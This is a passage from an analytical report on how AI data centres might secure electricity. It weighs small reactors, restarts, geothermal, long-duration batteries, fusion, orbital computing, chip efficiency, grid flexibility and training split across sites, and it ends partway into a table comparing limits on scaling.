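A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to drive a turbine. A *small modular reactor* (SMR) produces up to about 300 MW. X-energy's Xe-100 is an 80 MW design that uses tiny fuel particles with a coating that holds in radioactive material even at very high temperatures. X-energy expects this to allow an emergency planning zone of 400 metres instead of the usual 16 km, so a plant could stand close to a data centre.

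The capacity of small reactors in agreements with data centre operators rose from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW about a year later, according to the IEA. The agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* calls these "conditional offtake agreements", where offtake means buying a plant's output. They range from corporate partnerships to purchase agreements, according to its *Key questions on energy and AI*. One announcement, by the start-up Deep Fission, covers 12.5 GW of data centres and other large loads. If the IEA counted all of it, this announcement accounts for more than half of the year's growth.

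Companies are building far less. The main projects under way in North America are TerraPower's 345 MW plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and the first 300 MW reactor at Darlington, Ontario. They total about 0.65 GW, or 1.4% of the 45 GW, and the share would still be under 3% if other projects doubled that figure. Only two small reactors had entered service worldwide by early 2026, neither of them in the United States, according to *Nuclear fusion for AI* (Araiinejad and Nair, 2026).

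Licensing has become faster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave Kemmerer a construction permit in March 2026, and in November it approved four Xe-100 reactors at a chemical plant that Dow owns in Texas. The November approval was the NRC's third permit for an advanced reactor that year (NRC, 2026). The Xe-100 review took 18 months, less than X-energy had expected.

Dow has not yet decided to build. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that Dow will consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and that the plant could start up early in the next decade. Dow will need a separate licence to operate it. Udinmwen's article quotes a complaint that this two-step process pushes "critical safety questions to a later date", which could mean expensive changes after construction has begun.

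Kemmerer could open in 2030 at the earliest, about four years after its permit. If the Amazon-backed plant in Washington applied for its permit at the start of 2027 and took as long as these two projects at each stage, it would open in mid-2032. The three plants' first phases total 985 MW, so the country would have its first gigawatt of small reactors in 2032 or 2033. Amazon and X-energy are aiming for 5 GW by 2039.

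Fuel could delay some designs further. Most existing reactors use uranium with up to 5% uranium-235, the form that splits easily, but the Xe-100 and TerraPower's reactor need between 10% and 20%. Few factories can make this fuel, called HALEU. Orano, a French company, plans a large enrichment plant in Tennessee, but Voltgrid News' *Orano's Project IKE* (2026) reports that the plant is designed to enrich uranium only up to 10%, and that HALEU would need a separate plant later. The NRC's target date for finishing its review of the Tennessee plant has slipped from April to June 2027.

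Cost is a smaller obstacle for AI companies than for other buyers. Araiinejad and Nair cite an MIT estimate that power from a 300 MW water-cooled reactor would cost about 45% more than power from a mature large reactor. AI companies have shown they will pay such a premium, but mainly for power that comes early. Castilho (2026), in *Trying to Get Away From Gas Turbines, Data Centers Place Their Hopes*, reports that some experts wonder whether small reactors are mostly benefiting from good publicity.

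Smaller reactors may be tested sooner without supplying much power. Voltgrid News' *NANO Nuclear KRONOS* (2026) reports that NANO Nuclear hopes to fuel a microreactor in Illinois in 2029 or 2030. It would produce 45 MW of heat, enough for perhaps 15 MW of electricity. The company's agreements with data centres are not binding.

### Old reactors

Old reactors will probably supply more power before 2030 than any new design. Owners are trying to restart three American plants that closed largely because their electricity was too expensive. ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026) puts their combined capacity at 2.25 GW and reports that the government is lending up to $4.4 billion for the work. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of one, the Crane plant on Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island, and Google has a contract that supports another,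 Duane Arnold in Iowa.

No commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after its owner began to decommission it. The 805 MW Palisades plant in Michigan is the closest to doing so. Workers started loading fuel in August 2026 but stopped when a fuel assembly tilted. Engineers designed and built a machine to retrieve it in two weeks, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). By the end of November all the fuel was in place, but the owner still had to test the safety systems, heat the reactor and raise its power in steps.

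Crane should follow in 2027. Its owner, Constellation, aims to produce electricity before the end of that year (Acharya, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, 2026). If it succeeds, Crane and Palisades will together supply about 1.6 GW. Constellation avoided one of the usual delays by moving 760 MW of grid connection rights from another power plant (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Associated Press that plants of this age were designed for the natural disasters of their time, and that public money should go towards making them safer.

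Owners can also get more power from a working reactor by replacing its turbines, steam generators and controls, which is called an *uprate*. In October 2026 Google signed a 20-year agreement that will pay for 890 MW of uprates at 11 Constellation reactors, the first by 2028. Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion, or about $4,800 per kilowatt. World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026) also lists 190 MW that Amazon is supporting in Maryland and about 96 MW that Google is supporting in Georgia. Together with the restarts, these projects total about 3.4 GW.

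Many other nuclear deals add no capacity. Google will also buy 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants, and Amazon can buy up to 1,920 MW from a working plant in Pennsylvania. Such contracts may keep a plant from closing, but if it would have stayed open anyway, other customers have to find power elsewhere. Few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart, so the restarts are a one-time gain.

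### Enhanced geothermal power

Ordinary geothermal plants need a place where hot water already flows through underground rock. *Enhanced geothermal* systems create that flow in hot, dry rock. A company drills a well, pumps in water at high pressure to open cracks, and drills another well to bring the heated water back up. The heat drives a turbine, and the water goes down again. Many of the techniques come from shale gas drilling, so the technology draws on an existing industry.

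Fervo Energy connected the first unit of its Cape Station plant in Utah to the grid on 24 September 2026 and began commercial operation six days later, with a net output of 33 MW. EconoTimes' *Fervo Energy Company Declares First Cape Station Unit Operational* (2026) reports that two more units will bring the first phase to about 100 MW. Another 400 MW is under construction for 2028, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Fervo Energy's Cape Station* (2026).

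In all, Fervo Energy has contracts for 900 MW and puts the site's potential at more than 4 GW. If it opens 500 MW by the end of 2028 and adds another 500 MW over the next two years, enhanced geothermal capacity will pass 1 GW at the end of 2030. That would require Fervo to expand its output about 30-fold in four years, but each 33 MW unit is nearly a copy of the last, which should help its crews improve.

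AI companies have helped next-generation geothermal, though they weren't its only early customers. Google backed Fervo's pilot plant in Nevada, which has supplied the grid since 2023, and Meta has a deal for up to 150 MW from Sage Geosystems. California's demand for clean power probably mattered as much as AI for Fervo's Cape Station. Blum (2026), in *Fervo brings the first, next-gen geothermal power to the grid*, links Cape Station to the AI boom, but Fervo started work there in 2023, and Southern California Edison, a utility, agreed to buy 320 MW in 2024.

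An enhanced geothermal plant's output falls as the rock cools, and nobody has run a large one long enough to know how quickly. Pumping uses some of the power. High-pressure injection can also set off earthquakes, as it did at a project in South Korea in 2017. Patel (2026), in *Fervo's Cape Station Starts Commercial Operations, Marking Major Enhanced Geothermal Milestone*, says the technology must still overcome technical, economic and operational problems before it can scale, and Canary Media's *In global first, a next-gen geothermal plant goes live* points to high costs. The best rock in the United States is in the west, far from the mid-Atlantic's crowded grid.

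### Batteries that last for days

Most grid batteries can run at full power for only a few hours. That covers an evening but not a cloudy week, which is why an off-grid solar farm needs so many extra panels. The record battery order that the IEA describes matches an agreement that Google and the utility Xcel Energy announced in February 2026 for 300 MW of batteries from the start-up Form Energy. These batteries can run for 100 hours, so they store 30 GWh.

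Form's battery releases electricity as its iron reacts with oxygen from the air and rusts, and charging turns the rust back into iron. The materials are cheap enough to make storing energy for days affordable, but the battery returns less than half of the electricity it takes in. At 40% efficiency, Google's batteries would take in 75 GWh to deliver 30 GWh. They therefore make sense only where a grid often has cheap power to spare, such as on windy nights.

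Form has said it wants to make 500 MW a year by 2028. At that rate it would have built a gigawatt by about 2030. The factory could take longer to reach full speed, and nobody has yet shown that the batteries last for decades. A large order helps with the factory because the company can hire workers and install machines knowing that it has a customer.

### Fusion

Fusion joins light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. The fuel has to be far hotter than the centre of the Sun, and most designs hold it in place with powerful magnets. In 2023, Microsoft agreed to buy 50 MW from Helion Energy by 2028. Google has agreed to buy 200 MW from a plant that Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to open in Virginia in the early 2030s.

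Nobody has built a fusion power plant. Araiinejad and Nair favour giving fusion priority, but they call Helion's date "an aggressive target by any measure". They estimate that a mature magnetic plant would produce power for about $140 per megawatt-hour, which would compete with the most expensive solar power backed by storage. The first plants would cost more and might run only about 75% of the time. The two contracts total a quarter of a gigawatt. Investors would want to see a first plant run before they paid for several more, so even a company that opened one on time in the early 2030s would probably not reach a gigawatt until the late 2030s.

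### Computing in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the grid by putting AI chips on satellites. In a suitable orbit, solar panels are in sunlight nearly all the time, so a satellite needs few batteries. In late 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100 chip, and Google announced plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

Weight is the main difficulty. Sunlight in orbit carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert 30% of it would have to cover 2.4 square kilometres to supply 1 GW. The chips turn that power into heat, which can leave only as radiation because there is no air to carry it away. At 60°C, a radiator radiating from both sides sheds about 1,250 watts per square metre, so the radiators would cover another 0.8 square kilometres. If the whole system supplied 100 watts per kilogram, better than most of today's satellites, it would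 weigh 10,000 tonnes.

At $1,500 per kilogram, launching a 10,000-tonne orbital data center would cost $15 billion. Spread over five years, that is $3 billion a year, about five times the electricity bill of a 1 GW site on the ground. At $200 per kilogram, which Google thinks launch prices could reach by the mid-2030s, the cost would fall to $400 million a year and orbit would begin to compete. Operators also couldn't repair the chips, and a large training run would need very fast links between satellites. Orbit might still appeal to a company that couldn't get power on the ground at any price.

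### New wiring inside the data centre

AI's demand is changing electrical equipment sooner than power plants. A rack of Nvidia's AI servers drew about 13 kilowatts in 2020 and draws about 130 now, and Nvidia has announced one that will draw 600. According to the IEA, this rate of increase is unprecedented in electrical engineering.

Existing wiring can't easily supply a 600-kilowatt rack. Because power equals voltage times current, the rack would need 1,500 amps at 400 volts but only 750 at 800 volts. The heat lost in a cable is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the voltage cuts the copper needed for the same loss by three quarters. Data centres are therefore starting to move from 400-volt alternating current to 800-volt direct current. Direct current also avoids some wasteful conversions, as it does at off-grid solar sites.

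Makers of electric cars and solar equipment developed much of the technology for the new wiring, and installing it doesn't require a nuclear licence. Chip makers release new racks every year or two, so equipment companies have a deadline to meet and can learn quickly. If the new wiring cut a site's electricity use by 3%, fitting it to 33 GW of data centres would free about a gigawatt.

Supply could still hold it back. Solid-state transformers, which feed such a system from the grid, use 70% less material than ordinary transformers, but large ones are not yet commercially available. China refines 99% of the world's gallium, which some of the new power chips need, and makes about 60% of the ferrite cores for these transformers. The IEA also reports a severe shortage of power engineers.

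### Can AI speed up its own power supply?

All these dates assume that people do the work at roughly their present pace. AI systems already write software and carry out research, and some people expect them to design reactors, prepare permit applications and plan construction. If they did this well enough, they could shorten the wait for new power, by an amount that depends on how much of each project is intellectual work.

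| Stage of a new reactor | Main work | What AI could save |
|---|---|---|
| Design and safety analysis | Calculating and writing | A lot |
| Regulator's review | Reading and judging | Months |
| Decision to invest | Agreeing who bears the risk | Little |
| Fuel and heavy parts | Building and running factories | Little at first |
| Construction | Manual work in a fixed order | Some, through better planning |
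| Start-up tests | Running the machine in steps | Little |

Suppose Dow's Texas plant opened in 2032, seven years after the company applied for its permit, and half of that time was spent on engineering, review and paperwork. If AI did that half ten times as fast, the project would take 3.9 years. Doing it instantly would save only four more months. With the tenfold speedup, a reactor company that applied at the start of 2027 would open its plant near the end of 2030. That is too late for most training runs planned for that year but early enough to make a large difference in the mid-2030s.

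Even the stages of a project that consist mostly of thinking can't be completed by thinking alone. The NRC has finished reviewing Dow's permit, and the project is now waiting for Dow's board, which wants more certainty about cost. An AI could improve the cost estimate, but the best evidence would be a finished reactor. At Palisades, engineers quickly solved the problem of the tilted fuel, but planning had not prevented it.

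AI might shorten the physical stages too. Better simulations could replace some tests if regulators accepted them, and robots could do some of the building. The IEA reports that venture capital for AI in industry almost doubled in 2025. But companies would first have to build the robots and show that they can work on construction sites, and few will do so in time to affect plants that open by 2030.

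The greatest near-term gain from AI may be on the existing grid. Connection studies are largely calculations, so faster software could shorten the 34 months that power plants have typically waited for a connection agreement, though not the time utilities take to build the lines. AI can help operators carry more power on the lines they have. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier to using AI, and open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. Constellation has hired Google to use AI to lower the cost of new infrastructure, but the companies announced this only in October.

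AI should help most where engineers can build and test something quickly. A maker of power electronics can try a new circuit within weeks, and a geothermal company learns from every well.

Faster energy innovation would not necessarily end a shortage, because cheaper power makes larger models more attractive. In *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026), a developer chooses how capable an AI model to build, and a government chooses how much renewable capacity to provide. When a model's market value rises with capability at least as fast as its energy use, the developer builds at the frontier even if some of the power comes from fossil fuels. If AI then lowers the cost of renewable energy, but not by enough to replace fossil fuels entirely, the developer has even more reason to do so.

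## Can AI companies get by with less power, or use it more flexibly?

Without waiting for a new power plant, a company short of electricity can get more computing out of each watt, cut its use in the few hours when the grid is strained, or split a training run among several sites that each have some spare power. These options rely mostly on equipment that companies already buy, so they could help before 2030.

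### Where the power goes

Epoch AI calculated that a site full of Nvidia's GB200 servers running at full load draws 2.44 watts for each watt its GPUs draw. The rest of the server, including ordinary processors and the links between chips, draws 0.53 watts per GPU watt. Switches and management computers add 14% to the servers' power, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 40% to the power of all the computing equipment (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44). GPUs therefore take about 41% of the site's power, the rest of the servers 22%, other computing equipment 9%, and cooling, lighting and losses 29%.

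Cooling looks like the easiest part to cut. Companies such as Amazon and Google run their sites with an overhead of about 20%, and a site with a 40% overhead would use 14% less power if it matched them. But a company can make this saving only once, and it is smaller than the gain from half a year of progress in chips.

Data centre electricity use stayed almost flat in the 2010s, partly because businesses moved their computing from inefficient server rooms to modern cloud data centres. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that the big AI labs started in modern data centres, so they can't save electricity this way. Their savings will have to come from better chips and models, and from keeping the chips busier.

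### Why chips do more with each watt

The 40% yearly gain in AI chips' computation per watt is approximate. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives both that rate and a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies 29% a year. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, a gain of about 32% a year. A range of 30 to 40% is probably safer than any one of these figures.

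Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and designers have devoted more of each chip to the multiplications that AI needs. AI developers have also moved from 32-bit numbers to less precise 8-bit or even 4-bit ones. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, because the chip has less to calculate and less data to move. Epoch AI sees little room for further gains from lower precision.

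A company with a fixed supply of power gets these gains only if it replaces its chips. Swapping A100s for B200s would roughly triple a site's computing capacity without using more power. According to Epoch AI, leading developers typically stop using a chip for frontier training about 3.9 years after its release. A power shortage gives them a reason to replace chips sooner, as long as new chips are easier to get than new power.

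### Has scarce power changed chip design?

If Hicks was right about induced innovation, a shortage of power should push chip designers to focus on saving power. The best evidence that this has happened comes from Google, which designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that computing performance per watt now matters more than performance per dollar of total cost, because power for new data centres is hard to secure.

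This shows a change in priorities, but its effect on the chips is harder to find. Performance per watt improved steadily over all five TPU generations that the paper compares, and the earliest came out years before power was scarce. Computers in general have become more efficient since the 1940s, a trend known as *Koomey's law*. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the historical doubling time for efficiency at about 1.57 years, or a gain of 55% a year. Epoch AI regards the gains in AI chips as broadly in line with this trend, though if anything they have been slower.

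A better test is whether chips are improving faster per watt than per dollar, as they should if power is scarce. Epoch AI finds that computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, or grown 32% a year, while the power drawn by each dollar's worth of chips has stayed roughly flat. Computation per watt has therefore improved at about the same rate, which suggests that designers have not yet shifted noticeably towards saving power. Amazon still promotes its Trainium chips to investors mainly on price. It described the third generation, which began shipping in 2026, as 30 to 40% better on price and performance.

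The power shortage may not have affected chip efficiency yet. A new chip takes several years to design, so a shortage that companies began to feel around 2024 might not affect efficiency until chips released in 2027 or later. That lag would still be much shorter than the time it takes to develop any new kind of power plant. For now, most of the improvement in efficiency looks like progress that would have happened anyway, since chip makers have always had to limit the heat their chips produce.

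*Neuromorphic Computing* argues that progress with conventional chips is stalling and that further gains will need new devices and materials. It proposes chips that work more like brains, keeping memory and calculation together and sending signals only when needed. Such chips are far from large-scale use, so they are unlikely to affect the power needs of training runs in 2030.

### Less energy per task

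Software has improved faster than chips. The investor Tunguz reports that useful answers per watt from models small enough to run on a personal computer rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. The share of questions on which small models do as well as large ones also rose about 3.1-fold, from 23.2% to 71.3%, so the gain from models reflects better answers more than lower energy use per answer. The gain from chips is about 30% a year, close to the long-run trend.

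The chips in large data centres are getting better at running models too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure includes memory and the connections between chips, which ordinary counts of operations leave out. If the chips' power grew by the usual amount, about 1.9-fold, each watt could do roughly 2.5 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

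Companies report using little electricity per question. *How much electricity does AI consume?* (Ritchie, 2025) cites Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text question to its Gemini model and about 0.34 from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for an average ChatGPT question. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message is higher partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Ritchie warns that some tests measure only the GPUs and so can miss up to half of a site's consumption.

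### Why the savings have gone into larger models

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. Economists call this the *rebound effect*. *Expert Assessment* (2025) gives the example of Meta, whose electricity use for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged "additional novel AI use cases".

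Whether greater efficiency lowers or raises total electricity use depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. Suppose better technology doubles the computation per watt and halves the price of computation. If the elasticity of demand is 0.7, people buy 62% more computation and electricity use falls by 19%. If it is 1.2, they buy 130% more and electricity use rises by 15%.

Savings on electricity alone could not cause a large rebound in AI, because electricity is only about 7% of the cost of running an AI data centre. A chip that used half the power but cost the same would make computation only 3.5% cheaper. AI companies have used more computation because the price of chips per unit of computation has fallen about as fast as their efficiency has risen, and because larger models have attracted more users. The rebound is stronger if power is scarce, because a company that can't get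 more power will use what it saves to run more chips. Its consumption then stays at the limit however efficient it becomes.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for AI has no natural limit. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better with more computation. The paper predicts that even if hardware became 10 times as efficient and software 1,000 times, companies would use the savings to run longer reasoning and serve more users. This is plausible as long as extra computation keeps improving the answers.

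*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn et al., 2026) uses a model of the American energy system to estimate how much electricity AI will use. If chips never improved, AI data centres would use about 420 TWh a year in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050. With steady improvement, they would use much less. Changing how strongly customers respond to price moved consumption by no more than 5%, while assuming that spending on AI rises faster with income could raise it by about 150% by mid-century. The model is a poor guide to the next few years, though, because its main case implies that AI computing grows only about 3.5% a year after 2030, whereas the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

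### The Duke study of spare capacity

The estimate that data centres could use 76 GW of spare capacity on the American grid comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025). They collected hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas, which together serve 95% of the country's peak demand. For each area, they took the highest summer and winter demand as the most the grid could serve in that season. They then added a constant new load and calculated how much of it the operator would have to cut to stay below the limit.

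For example, suppose an area's summer record is 100 GW. If existing customers are using 95 GW and new data centres want 10 GW, the data centres have to give up 5 GW for that hour. Adding up these cuts over a year gives:

*curtailment rate = Σ max(0, Dₕ + L − P) ÷ (8,760 × L)*

Here *Dₕ* is existing demand in hour *h*, *L* is the new load and *P* is the seasonal record. Norris and colleagues adjusted *L* until the rate, averaged over the nine years, matched a chosen limit. The last column of the table is the total cut divided by the number of hours it covers.

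| Limit on yearly cuts | New load the grid could take | Hours with some cut each year | Average length of a cut | Average size of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours | 26% |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours | 25% |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours | 24% |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours | 24% |

The results are so large because the average area's mean demand over the year is only 53% of its peak. On the recent trend, American AI data centres will need about 93 GW more by the end of 2029, and 76 GW would cover four-fifths of that. But the spare capacity is not always where developers want it. With cuts of 0.25%, Texas has room for 6.5 GW, while data centres there have asked to connect more than 20 times as much. Factories and other new customers can also use the spare capacity, and once it is filled the grid will need new plants again.

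The calculation ignores transmission limits within each area, so a data centre could overload the line that serves it even while total demand stays below the record. Norris and colleagues say their results "cannot be taken as an accurate estimate" of how much new demand the grid could serve. They also left out the time that power plants need to start up or change their output. They applied the summer limit in spring and autumn, when owners shut many plants for maintenance, so less power would be available than they assumed.

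Other simplifications make the estimate too low. Grids keep more power plants than they need to meet the highest demand ever recorded, and the study doesn't count this reserve. Real data centres also don't draw full power all the time.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, by Varun Sivaram, presented the study as evidence that about 100 GW could connect soon with no new plants or grid upgrades. Norris and colleagues had warned against this reading. Sivaram also founded Emerald AI, which sells software that makes data centres flexible, so he has a commercial interest in the larger claim.

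### Would AI companies accept the cuts?

Utilities have long paid customers to use less electricity when the grid is strained, which is called *demand response*. Data centres rarely took part. Norris and colleagues say this was because the payments were small, data centres had promised their customers near-perfect service, and many buildings house several tenants who would all have to agree.

Flexibility is worth far more if it gets a data centre connected sooner. A site that cuts its annual electricity use by 0.25% loses about 22 hours of full operation. At a rental price of $2.40 an hour per H100 chip, that is $5.3 million a year for 100,000 chips, compared with $2.1 billion for opening a year late. If the cuts totalled 85 hours a year and lasted 1.7 hours each, there would be about 50 interruptions. Even if restarting the work took another hour of full operation each time, the extra loss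 would be only $12 million.

AI work is also easier to interrupt than most computing. In *Bridging the Gap*, a Goldman Sachs report, Long and Lee (2025) point out that developers regularly save the state of a training run, so they can stop and resume it. A chatbot's answer can take about 20 seconds to write, so a user in New York would hardly notice the extra 0.17 seconds each way if a computer in Tokyo answered the question. Long and Lee add that AI services already fail about as often as the least reliable class of data centre, which is designed to run 99.671% of the time and so allows for more downtime than the 0.25% cut would cause.

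Instead of stopping the chips, operators can often lower their voltage and speed, which reduces power by a larger percentage than it reduces computing. Batteries could also cover most cuts. Covering an average cut at a 1 GW site would take about 0.44 GWh of stored energy, though the worst cuts would take much more.

Moving work to another site helps only if that site has idle chips. A company that is short of computing has few idle chips, so it would have to delay some of its work. Chatbot queries are hard to delay because users want answers immediately, and many users are busiest in the afternoon, when grid demand is often high. Training runs and experiments can wait, so they are better suited to flexible connections.

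### Flexible connections in practice

xAI has used a form of flexibility at its first Memphis data centre. Epoch AI reports that the site takes power from the grid when demand is low and switches to its own generators at peak times. The computing never has to stop, but the company needs generators that it will rarely use, and gas turbines are scarce.

Regulators are starting to require flexibility. In July 2026, Texas approved a data centre beside a wind farm on condition that it cut its power use quickly in grid emergencies. Wilden (2026) reports in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* that the order could become a model for similar projects but also limits the site's participation in demand response. Muthiah and Parmar (2026), of the consultancy ICF, write in *How load flexibility buys time for America's data center boom* that developers in regions short of power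 increasingly have to supply their own power or agree to be flexible.

OpenAI promised in November 2026 to cut electricity use during grid emergencies at the American campuses it develops itself (Geman 2026, *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*). It is testing the scheme in Georgia (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand*). Such a promise can help prevent blackouts, but it speeds up data centers' connection to the grid only if the grid operator can rely on the cut when deciding which lines and plants to build.

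Google has instead arranged to pay other customers to use less power, which lets its own chips keep running. In October it signed a deal with Voltus for a 1 GW *virtual power plant*, a group of customers who together free up as much power as a plant would supply (Knox, 2026, *Google signs deal with Voltus to pay consumers to cut back energy usage*). Demand response is already an established industry, with 33 GW registered in the wholesale markets in 2023, but Google's deal is small next to the 76 GW in the Duke study.

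Utilities and data centre companies still have no common rules for how much a site must cut its power use, how quickly and how often. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) found that both sides wanted a bargain and were still looking for such guidelines in June. In *Data centers don't need special treatment to get power faster* (2026), Madaeni, the head of the energy company Verse, argues that projects should get a clearer route to service if grid operators can predict and control their demand and trust them to pay. Agreements made one project at a time can add a few gigawatts, but using most of the room that Norris and colleagues found would need standard terms.

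### One training run on 23 sites

Epoch AI designed its 10 GW training run to use spare power near gas plants in the eastern United States. The largest block of spare power was about 800 MW, at a Maryland plant that generates 2% of what it could over a year. The run would use about 3.7 million GPUs for 100 days and perform 5×10²⁸ operations, about 100 times as many as Grok 4's training took.

A model learns by processing a large batch of text and calculating how to adjust its *parameters*, the numbers that store what it has learned. The proposed adjustments are called the *gradient*. In Epoch AI's design, every site has a full copy of the model and processes a share of each batch proportional to its computing capacity. The sites then combine their gradients and make the same update to every copy. They pass the data both ways around a ring of optical fibre, and each link must carry about as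 much data as the model contains.

Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the gradient would contain about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million billion bits). A link carrying 6 petabits a second would send it in 0.19 seconds, and light would take another 0.024 seconds to travel 4,800 km through the fibre. The exchange for each batch would therefore take about 0.22 seconds, compared with the 4.8 seconds the chips would need to process the batch. Even if the chips waited during every exchange, the run would take at most five days longer.

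The links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but they would cost little compared with the rest of the project. Epoch AI estimated about $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for the switches, against $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

The result depends heavily on batch size. Epoch AI assumed 1.1 billion *tokens* (pieces of words) per batch, while the largest batch used for DeepSeek's V3 model had 63 million. With batches that small, the sites would have to exchange gradients every 0.27 seconds, and the exchange would take nearly as long as the computing. More fibre would not solve this, because light alone would take almost a tenth of that time to go around the ring. Epoch AI expects larger batches to work because research suggests that the useful batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training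 data. This extrapolation is reasonable but goes far beyond published practice.

Developers may not need to push the method this far, because much of the computing in a real run would probably go to generating practice data and training the model on its own attempts at tasks. Sites can do this work while communicating less often.

Splitting a run across sites does not add any power. The gas plants in Epoch AI's design have spare capacity because they run mainly when demand peaks, so the data centres beside them would have to cut back at those times. This is largely the same spare capacity that Norris and colleagues counted, so adding the two estimates would count most of it twice. But splitting a run does make it easier to cut back. If a heat wave forced one of the 23 sites to halve its power use, the run would lose only about 2% of its computing, and the other sites could carry on.

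### Why big campuses come first

Developers prefer one large site when they can get enough power for it. Spreading a project across several sites means relying on long fibre links that can fail, getting permits in several states, and synchronizing more machines. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that need constant communication between chips, which distant sites may not be able to run. One developer has designed a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming that can grow to 10 GW. Epoch AI expects companies to use single sites for training runs of up to about a gigawatt, and to split runs above 10 GW among sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

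Utilities may prefer smaller sites. A utility that builds lines for a 5 GW customer takes a large loss if the customer fails, but it could more easily find another user for a few hundred megawatts. Also, even the highest-capacity American transmission lines carry only about 6 to 7 GW over long distances.

Companies have already split some training runs. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several buildings, probably close together, and estimates that the run drew about 40 MW. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. That model was less than 1/200 the size of the one in Epoch AI's design. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported in 2025 that companies were quietly turning to several data centres to get around power limits.

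Training over the ordinary internet is unlikely to produce the most capable models. Clark (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, a model of about 30 billion parameters trained this way in April 2025. Epoch AI calculates that a typical business connection could exchange gradients in under a second only for models of up to about 560 million parameters, so projects like this need ways to communicate much less.

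The largest companies are building private links instead. Microsoft wants to connect its big AI data centres, including Fairwater in Wisconsin, so they can train models together. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the aim as splitting a 10 GW run into ten blocks of about a gigawatt. Published examples are far smaller, but developers reveal little about how they train their newest models, so larger split runs may already have happened.

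If training runs grow as EPRI expects, developers will probably need to split them across sites by 2030. The largest site now under construction could not power even the smallest run in EPRI's range for that year.

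## Will electricity run short before chips, money or public consent?

AI companies can do more with the available power by splitting training runs, cutting use at peak hours and buying better chips. How much they need these measures depends on what else is scarce, and analysts disagree about that, partly because some consider a whole country and others a single site.

### Who thinks electricity is the limit?

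The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, takes the strongest position. In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, it calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. The rated capacity of American power plants has grown by 172 GW since 2010, but grid planners count only what they expect to be running when demand is highest. PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, counts 95% of a nuclear plant's capacity, 84% of a coal plant's, 78% of a gas plant's and 13% of a solar farm's. Using these percentages, CSIS finds that dependable capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have shrunk. It concludes that the country has effectively no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centres needs a matching gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region.

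The Duke University study found room for 76 GW, but only for customers willing to cut back at the peak. CSIS is still right about data centres that want full power at every hour.

Epoch AI took nearly the opposite view in a December 2025 newsletter titled "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?" It argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, because AI companies can afford to pay for ways around it.

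Others think the world has enough electricity, but companies can't get it where and when they want it. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck — it's energy production*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin's business school blames the shortage on "local bottlenecks created by fast deployment of large data centres".

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI chips and data centres, estimates in *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) that the American grid will have no dependable capacity to spare by 2027. It still forecasts that the United States will add 84 GW of data centres a year by 2030, up from 21 GW in 2026, because it expects more than half of the new sites from 2028 to generate their own power.

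### Epoch AI's comparison of four limits

The most systematic comparison is Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030, which estimated the largest training run each input would allow. The table counts chips in *H100 equivalents*, the number of H100 chips with the same total computing power.

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
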